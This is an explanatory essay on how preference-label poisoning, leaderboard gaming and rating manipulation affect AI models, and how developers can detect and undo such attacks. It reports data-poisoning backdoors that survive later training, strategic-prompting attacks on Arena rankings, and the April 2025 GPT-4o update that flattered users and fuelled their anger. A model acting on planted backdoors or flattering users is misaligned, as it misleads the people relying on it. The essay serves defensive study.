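A method that returns 80% is correct in one case and wrong by 10 points in the other. The safest answer is 75%, which is wrong by 5 points in both. No method that uses only the labels can guarantee a smaller error.

El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2022), in *On the Impossible Safety of Large AI Models*, use the same reasoning to prove a general limit. They consider N users, of whom f are dishonest. Each user contributes a list of numbers, which in AI training would describe how that user's data would change the model. Every list lies within a distance Δ of zero. The researchers prove that no method can guarantee an estimate of the honest users' average with an error smaller than

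f × Δ / (N − f)

In the example, each label for A counts as 1 and each label for B as −1, so Δ is 1. With 100 fakes among 1,100 raters, the formula gives 100/1,000, or 0.1. The scale from −1 to 1 is two units wide, so this is an error of 5 percentage points, as in the table.

The limit depends on how much honest people can differ. If their contributions were always identical, an honest majority would be enough to identify the right answer. El-Mhamdi and colleagues cite several proofs that learning can resist poisoning when most users are honest and each supplies enough data from the same distribution. A road with many honest probes comes fairly close to meeting these conditions.

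An earlier paper, *Collaborative Learning in the Jungle* (El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues, 2020), proves a related limit for the training process itself. It considers a network of computers that each hold their own data and train a model together. Let h be the number of honest computers and f the number of dishonest ones. K is the largest difference between the gradients that two honest computers would calculate for the same model. At the end of ideal training, the average gradient for the honest data would be zero. The paper proves that no method can guarantee to bring it below about

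(2f / h) × K

With 10 dishonest computers and 1,000 honest ones, this is 2% of K.

The proof assumes that each computer's loss is never negative and changes smoothly as the model changes, and that the initial loss and the random variation in the gradients are bounded. It also assumes that the attacker knows the data and the algorithm, controls all the dishonest computers and can delay messages. However, the honest computers can verify who sent each message, which prevents Sybil attacks. If an attacker could create more identities, f would grow and the limit would become worse.

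The 2022 result is closer to preference tuning, because a developer who stores all the labels in one place doesn't have to deal with delayed messages. It too describes the worst case. If 1% of users are dishonest, the guaranteed error need not exceed about 1% of Δ, which may be harmless. The danger is greater on an obscure subject. If 40 of 140 labels are fake, the formula gives 0.4Δ, or 20 percentage points.

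El-Mhamdi and colleagues argue that the problem is much worse for large models. For a model with a trillion parameters and one dishonest user in every thousand, they calculate that no method can guarantee a squared error below a million. The calculation assumes that the differences between honest users grow with the square root of the number of parameters. A large distance between two models' parameters also doesn't show that the models would behave very differently. The proof is therefore strong evidence that a limit exists, but the figure of a million is a poor measure of how much harm an attacker could do.

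The limit also applies only to methods that have no other information. If payment records showed that 100 of the raters who chose B shared one bank account, the developer could tell which column of the table was more likely to be true.

### Sincere votes on chosen questions

Attackers can also exploit differences between questions while voting sincerely. Fleisig and colleagues tested how far a model's supporters could change a public ranking through strategic prompting, which means asking only the kinds of question that the model answers unusually well.

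The researchers split their dataset of Arena votes by language. For each model, they found the language in which it ranked highest. They then added up to 10,000 copies of real comparisons in that language and recalculated the overall ranking. Some models rose by as many as 15 places.

| Model | Language of the added prompts | Original rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reka Core | Hungarian | 33rd | 18th |
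| Llama 3.1 8B | Croatian | 38th | 23rd |
| Phi-3 Medium | Scots | 46th | 32nd |

As few as 500 added votes could change a model's rank. The method also worked when prompts were grouped by whether they involved mathematics, creativity, specialist knowledge or complexity, raising models by up to 14 places. Combining strategic prompting with extra copies of a competing model raised one model by 45 places.

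The largest rises may be partly due to luck. The researchers included any language with at least 20 comparisons, and a model could win 15 out of 20 by chance. Copying those comparisons hundreds of times would repeat the same lucky result, whereas new votes from Hungarian speakers would probably be less one-sided. Models tended to rise further when their best language had fewer comparisons, which fits this explanation. But models do differ in ability, so luck is unlikely to explain the whole effect.

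Identity checks do not help, because the attacker can be a real person using a genuine account. Hiding the models' names doesn't help either, because the attacker doesn't need to work out which models wrote the answers. Limiting votes per account would slow the attack, but a group of supporters could share the work.

The outlier filter proposed in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* assumes that honest users have similar preferences among models. It might flag an attacker who kept voting for the 33rd-ranked model, but it would also flag honest people who normally write in Hungarian and find that model good at it. If the site compared the attacker only with other people who write in Hungarian, the attacker's votes would look normal.

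Fleisig and colleagues suggest grouping similar prompts and giving each group equal weight, so that extra Hungarian votes would not give Hungarian more influence on the ranking. But their data covered about 40 languages. With equal weights, each would determine about 2.5% of a model's score, and 20 votes in a rare language would count as much as all the votes in English. An attacker could dominate the rare language with a few dozen votes. The site would also have to decide which groups to use, and an attacker could look for a subject that spanned several of them.

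The researchers also outline a formula in which each repeated vote on similar prompts adds less influence than the one before. This would avoid fixed groups, but they have not tested it.

### When there is a right answer

The traffic comparison works better for labels about facts. If raters disagree about a share price, at least one of them must be wrong, just as when probes on the same road report very different speeds.

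This covers some of the most harmful attacks, including the false financial news and insecure code in the experiments by Hillel and colleagues. It covers a much smaller share of ordinary disagreements, since errors contributed to at most about a quarter of the disagreements Zhang, Wang and colleagues examined.

Safety is partly a matter of fact and partly a matter of judgment. An expert can establish whether instructions for making a poison would work, but people may still disagree about whether a model should answer a borderline question. One prompt in MultiPref asked for acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet. One answer said there were none, and the other offered some.

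*Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) measured how often AI models disagreed when they labelled examples from BeaverTails, a public safety dataset. Each pair of models disagreed on 10% to 20% of the examples, even when both came from the same family. Based on earlier research, the paper argues that people would probably disagree more, but it did not test this. If they do, a developer who removed every unusual safety label would remove many honest judgements about what should count as safe.

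### Looking for agreement between opposing groups

A developer could trust a judgement more when people who usually disagree both support it. Community Notes, a system on the social network X, works this way. Users write notes to correct misleading posts, and other users rate how helpful the notes are. Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, explain that the algorithm predicts each rating as

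rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

Here μ is the general tendency to give high ratings, i_u is how generous rater u is, and i_n is how helpful note n is. The values f_u and f_n are the positions of the rater and the note on a single scale of opinion, such as left to right. If a note is at 0.6, a rater at 0.5 will tend to rate it 0.3 higher and a rater at −0.5 will tend to rate it 0.3 lower. Support from only one side therefore raises the note's estimated bias more than its estimated helpfulness. The basic rule is to publish a note if i_n is above 0.4 and f_n is between −0.5 and 0.5.

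Truong and colleagues ran the real algorithm on simulated ratings of 20,000 notes by 10,750 people. Even when every rater was honest, it left more than 40% of the helpful notes unpublished in every condition with a realistic pattern of ratings. In a smaller test where every rater judged every note, it missed only 1.3%. Preference labels are usually even sparser than ratings of notes, since most chatbot answers have only one rater.

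The researchers then added people who gave low ratings to any note they thought was helpful. When about 12% of raters did this consistently, the algorithm published none of the helpful notes. It filters out raters who often disagree with its final decisions, and this worked well when there were fewer bad raters. At about 12%, the bad raters had enough influence to change those decisions, so they no longer appeared to disagree with them. A coordinated minority of 5% to 20% could also block helpful notes with a particular slant.

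These were simulations, and recruiting 12% of all raters on a large platform would be difficult. But the results show that agreement across groups can be easy to block, even if it is hard to fake.

Requiring agreement is also unsuitable for matters of taste. If one group likes long answers and another likes short ones, they will never agree on the necklace question. The developer would discard both groups' labels and learn nothing about what either wants.

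### Learning each group's view separately

Another approach is to accept that groups differ and estimate what each one prefers. *NUTMEG* (2025) describes a statistical method that allows the majority and the minority to have different correct labels for the same item, and estimates how reliable each annotator is. In simulations, the method could usually tell real disagreement between the groups from spam. As the share of spam rose from zero to 25%, its accuracy for the minority fell by an average of 4.22%. It did worse on items that few minority annotators had labelled.

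Zhang, Wang and colleagues propose a method that does not need separate groups. They found that standard reward models scored one answer above the other by about as much when annotators were divided as when they agreed, so they trained reward models to predict a range of scores for each answer instead of a single number. These models identified which pairs of answers would divide people with an AUC 0.16 higher than that of standard reward models. A developer could use this to avoid training a model as if everybody agreed. But the range would reflect fake as well as real disagreement, so an attacker could make a settled question look controversial.

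Separating raters into groups can also make an attack easier. In the earlier example, 100 fakes were about 9% of all 1,100 raters. If the developer asks raters which group they belong to, and the fakes all claim to be in the minority of 200, they make up a third of that group. The formula from El-Mhamdi and colleagues then gives a minimum guaranteed error of 25 percentage points for the minority's view, instead of 5. A developer who wants to learn what a small group prefers would therefore need particularly good evidence that its members are real.

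## How long does the damage last, and can it be undone?

A false jam on a traffic map disappears by itself. Wang and colleagues found that a jam stayed on Waze for 25 to 30 minutes if nobody else drove along the road. Once the average speed returned to normal, Waze removed the jam within 2 to 5 minutes. The jam that Ben Sinai and colleagues created on the Technion campus lasted about 20 minutes after their bots stopped driving.

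An attacker who wants a road to stay red on the map for a month has to send false reports for the whole month. In a 50-minute test by Wang and colleagues, three slow cars had to loop back every ten minutes to outweigh two fast ones. By contrast, someone who poisons a model can stop once the developer has trained on the false ratings.

### Why a map recovers and a model may not

A map recovers because the software keeps replacing old reports with new ones. The simulated service in Ingolstadt used only speeds from the last five minutes. If the Sybils on such a service stop reporting at noon, their reports no longer affect the map after 12:05, however many they sent that morning.

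Honest drivers who ignore the detour and take the empty road speed up the correction, even if they don't know the map is wrong, because they send the road's true speed to the service. Unless other users confirm them, false accident reports also expire, after about 20 minutes in the Technion tests and 30 in the later ones. The copies on Google Maps lasted about as long as the originals on Waze.

This correction fails if the false jam diverts every driver whose data would have contradicted it. The map then stays wrong until the last false reports expire, which the attacker can delay by sending more.

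False speeds can also remain in a road's historical average. Suppose a service calculates the usual speed for Mondays at 8 am from the last 17 weeks, weighting each week equally. If the true speed is always 65 mph but one week's figure is a false 10 mph, the average falls to 61.8 mph ((16 × 65 + 10) / 17) and stays there for 17 weeks. That drop is too small to look like a jam, but an attacker who returned every Monday could make it much larger.

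The effect of false feedback on a model does not expire on its own. Developers collect ratings in batches and use them to adjust the model's weights, the numbers that determine its answers. Deleting the ratings afterwards does not change the weights. The developer gives all its users the same model until the next update, which may start from the same weights or reuse the stored ratings.

Later users are also less likely to correct the error than drivers are. They have to ask about the right subject, recognise that the answer is false and bother to click thumbs down. Somebody who asks about an unfamiliar company's shares may believe the false answer and even give it a thumbs up. Feedback on other subjects probably does little to help, as Hillel and colleagues suggest.

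Further training sometimes suppresses an attack. Sanderson and colleagues found that clean preference tuning suppressed a backdoor planted during fine-tuning. They argue that the tuning only deactivated the backdoor, because the combined attack, which also poisoned the preference labels, worked. But in those tests the poisoned labels replaced clean preference tuning, so the tests don't show that a backdoor can return after clean tuning.

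A three-stage test comes closer to answering that question. The researchers poisoned the fine-tuning examples, ran clean DPO, and then used reinforcement learning with a reward model that had 5% of its labels poisoned. The backdoor did not come back. A backdoor they introduced during DPO survived the reinforcement learning, although the reward model in that test was poisoned too. Clean training may permanently remove some attacks, but a developer cannot count on it.

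### The ChatGPT update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a sycophantic update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The update flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. Ratings from ordinary users, not attackers, contributed to this behaviour because OpenAI had given them too much influence.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. The company trains its models by reinforcement learning, with several reward signals for qualities such as correctness, safety and popularity with users. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy under control.

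An example with invented numbers shows how a change in weights can have this effect. Suppose an honest answer scores 1 point higher than a flattering one on the main signal but 2 points lower in user ratings. If ratings count for 20% of the total, the honest answer wins by 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 2, or 0.4 points. If they count for 40%, the flattering answer wins by 0.2 points, so training now favours flattery even though the ratings haven't changed.

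Ratings may not have been the only cause. The update also changed how the model used fresher data and memory, the feature that lets ChatGPT draw on a user's past conversations. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and said each change had looked beneficial on its own.

OpenAI's tests before release missed the problem. Its standard evaluations looked good, but none of the ones it used to decide whether to release a model measured sycophancy. A small group of users tried the new model in an A/B test, which compares two versions, and seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive results from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

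The A/B test was poorly suited to finding this fault because its measures included thumbs up and thumbs down. Users who liked flattery would have rewarded it in the test just as they had in the training data. A developer who trains on ratings needs at least one test that does not depend on them.

The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI had decided something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt (the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives with every conversation), and this quickly reduced much of the effect. On Monday it began returning users to the previous version. This took about 24 hours because the company wanted to avoid causing new problems. The episode lasted about five days.

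This fault was fairly easy to notice because flattery can appear in almost any conversation, and OpenAI reported in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. A false claim about one company would appear in far fewer conversations, and the people who saw it might not know it was false, so it could easily last through several updates.

### Keeping records and waiting

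A developer has a much better chance of undoing an attack if it has recorded where each label came from. A useful record would include the account, the date, the prompt, the version of the model that wrote the answer and every training run that used the label. If the developer later learns that somebody sold an account, it can find all the labels from that account and all the models they affected. Without a list of training runs, it would not know which earlier models were safe.

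Such records create a privacy risk because they connect people to their conversations, possibly for years. A developer can reduce the risk by replacing account names with random codes and storing the key separately. Labels from public collections may come with too little information to trace. Correcting a poisoned collection also does not fix the copies that other developers have already downloaded.

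AI developers have a clear advantage over a live map because they have time to inspect data before using it. A traffic service has to use a speed within minutes, since an hour-old speed is of little use for judging current traffic, whereas a person's choice between two explanations of photosynthesis is about as useful a month later. The developer can hold back a whole batch and look for patterns that checking labels one at a time would miss, such as 100 recent ratings that all favour the same claim about an obscure company.

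Waiting also lets other evidence arrive. A rater might approve a claim today about tomorrow's share prices, which anybody can check by the end of the week. During the delay, the developer may also discover that several of the accounts belong to one person, and can then remove their labels before any model is trained on them.

Some developers are giving up part of this advantage to improve their products faster. Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, collects billions of tokens (pieces of text) from users' interactions with a model and can produce a new version every five hours. The feedback it uses includes whether a user kept a suggested edit or sent a dissatisfied reply, according to Daily Dose of DS, which dates Cursor's account to March 2026. For its Tab model, which suggests code, Cursor reported taking 1.5 to 2 hours to release a version and collect data for the next training step,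 a pace it called fast for the industry.

People could read only a tiny sample of the data in a few hours, so most of the inspection would have to be automatic. An attacker could also see on the same day whether an attack had worked and adjust it, but the developer could release a correction just as quickly.

### Testing for a change nobody asked for

The next chance to stop an attack comes after training but before release. Cursor runs each new version through a set of tests to check for any loss of quality. But general tests are unlikely to catch an attack as narrow as those in the MIT experiments.

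A better test would compare the new model's answers with the previous version's on the subjects covered by the latest feedback. The attack that Hillel and colleagues studied makes this easier, because the attacker's prompts contain the false statement. A developer could turn those prompts into plain questions and look for answers that have changed. The test should include both open-ended and multiple-choice questions, since the same model often chose a false statement from a list without repeating it in an open-ended answer.

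A backdoor could still pass this test if the questions did not include its trigger. To catch combined attacks like those Sanderson and colleagues studied, the developer needs to test a model trained on the data from every stage, as well as testing each supplier's data separately.

### Tracing a fault back to its labels

If a developer finds a fault but doesn't know which labels caused it, influence functions can help. These estimate how a model would change if one training example counted slightly more. Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, applied them to reward models. Their method needs a small validation set, which is a collection of comparisons with trusted labels. The score for training label i is

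I_i = −g_valᵀ H⁻¹ g_i

Here g_i is the gradient for that label, g_val is the gradient for the validation set, and the matrix H describes how sharply the training loss rises as the weights move away from their trained values. A positive score means giving the label more weight in training would make the model worse on the trusted comparisons. The developer can inspect the labels with the highest scores first.

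The researchers tested this on 15,000 comparisons from Anthropic's public dataset. They flipped about 6.6% of the labels to favour longer answers in one version, and about 4.2% to favour sycophantic answers in another. The method detected the length bias with an AUC of 0.80 and the sycophancy with 0.711. Other methods that scored each label reached about 0.6.

They also tried the method on the original labels. People reviewed the 100 labels that seemed most harmful and 100 chosen at random:

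| Reviewers' judgement | 100 most suspect labels | 100 random labels |
|---|---|---|
| Label was wrong | 47 | 13 |
| Label was right | 38 | 69 |
| Neither answer was better | 15 | 18 |

Reviewing the 100 suspect labels turned up more than three times as many errors as random checking. But a developer who deleted all 100 automatically would have lost 38 correct labels, so the method is better for choosing which labels to review than for deciding which to delete.

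The main difficulty is that the developer must know what kind of fault to look for. The validation set for length bias contained short, helpful answers, and the one for sycophancy contained helpful answers without flattery. As few as 50 comparisons could be enough, but a set from a different public dataset lowered the AUC to 0.62. This suggests influence functions would be most useful after somebody had noticed a false claim. The developer could then write 50 correct comparisons about that subject and search for the labels that opposed them. The study did not test this on a deliberate attack.

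The computing time is manageable for a moderately sized dataset. For 100,000 labels, the researchers needed 11.1 hours to calculate and compress the gradients and 92 seconds to calculate the scores. An earlier method took 28.8 hours. *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning* (2025) also found the approach promising for removing bad preference labels, but tested it on only one small dataset because it requires so much computation.

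Tracing would have been less useful after the GPT-4o update. It might have identified the ratings that encouraged flattery, but those came from honest users. OpenAI needed to change how much the ratings counted, and excluding suspicious accounts would not have done that.

### Going back to an earlier model

Reverting to an earlier model is the fastest complete remedy if the developer has a version from before the attack, and it doesn't require identifying the false ratings. But the developer needs to know when the attack began, because going back one version won't help if the false ratings entered training three updates ago.

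Rolling back to an earlier model also discards the improvements the developer has made since. OpenAI's rollback removed an update meant to incorporate user feedback, improve memory and use fresher data. If the developer then trains a new model on the same stored labels, the fault may return.

Changing the system prompt is even faster, as OpenAI showed, and the new prompt could instruct a model to stop repeating a particular falsehood. But this doesn't change the weights, so the problem could reappear wherever somebody used the model without that prompt.

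### Retraining without the suspect labels

A more selective remedy is to remove the suspect labels and train again. Repeating all of a large model's training can cost hundreds of millions of dollars, according to *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (2026). But preference tuning comes near the end, so a developer that saved a copy of the model from just before that stage can redo the tuning without repeating the much larger job of pretraining.

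Retraining removes only the labels that somebody has found. Let D be all the training data, S the false labels the developer knows about and S_full all the false labels in D. If A is the training process, then retraining gives the developer

A(D \ S)

which is a model trained on everything except S. The developer wants A(D \ S_full). Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, argue that researchers have confused these two goals. They use "untraining" for removing the effect of particular examples, and "unlearning" for removing a whole behaviour when only some of the examples that taught it are known.

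Suppose an attacker used ten accounts to give ten false ratings each, and the developer found six of the accounts. Retraining without those six accounts' ratings would still include 40 false ratings. If those are enough to teach the model the same claim, removing the other 60 might make little difference.

The number the developer has to find probably depends on the attack. In the pretraining experiments by Souly and colleagues, 250 poisoned documents created a backdoor but 100 did not, so finding 60% of the 250 might have been enough. But *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026) reports that existing methods for removing manipulated data quickly become less effective when people have identified less than 80% of it.

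### Removing the effect without retraining

Machine unlearning is meant to make a finished model behave as if it had never seen certain data, with much less computing than retraining. *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* (Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues, 2024) tested eight methods under favourable conditions. Each method got every poisoned example and up to 10% of the computing used in the original training. None matched retraining across all the attacks.

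The results varied by attack and method. In one attack, 1,250 poisoned images out of 50,000 reduced an image classifier's accuracy to 69.6%. Continuing to train it on the clean images raised this to 86.7%, close to the 89.2% that retraining achieved. But the same method usually failed against attacks meant to make a model misclassify particular examples. Another method, which reverses the training steps for the poisoned examples, worked against some attacks on the image classifier but not on a language model. In the test with 1,250 poisoned images, it reduced the classifier's accuracy to chance.

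Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest two reasons for these failures. Poisoned examples move a model's weights further than ordinary examples, so reversing the change takes more training. They also tend to move the weights in a direction that clean examples hardly affect. Further training on clean data then improves the model in other ways but leaves the poisoned change in place. The researchers found support for both explanations in much simpler models. The second resembles the MIT explanation for why false ratings persist.

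These experiments used small models and did not involve preference labels. The language model, GPT-2, had 355 million parameters and learned to classify film reviews as positive or negative. Better methods may work on preference-tuned chatbots, but developers would need good evidence before relying on them.

Developers can also easily overestimate how well unlearning has worked. Triantafillou and colleagues describe a finding that some methods stop a model from producing the exact sentence they target but leave it able to express the same idea in other words. After such a correction, a model might no longer answer that the S&P 500 "drops 9%" but could still say that American shares had lost almost a tenth of their value. A common test, which checks whether an outsider can tell that particular examples were in the training data, would not reveal this. The developer would have to ask about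 the false claim in many ways, including some the attacker never used.
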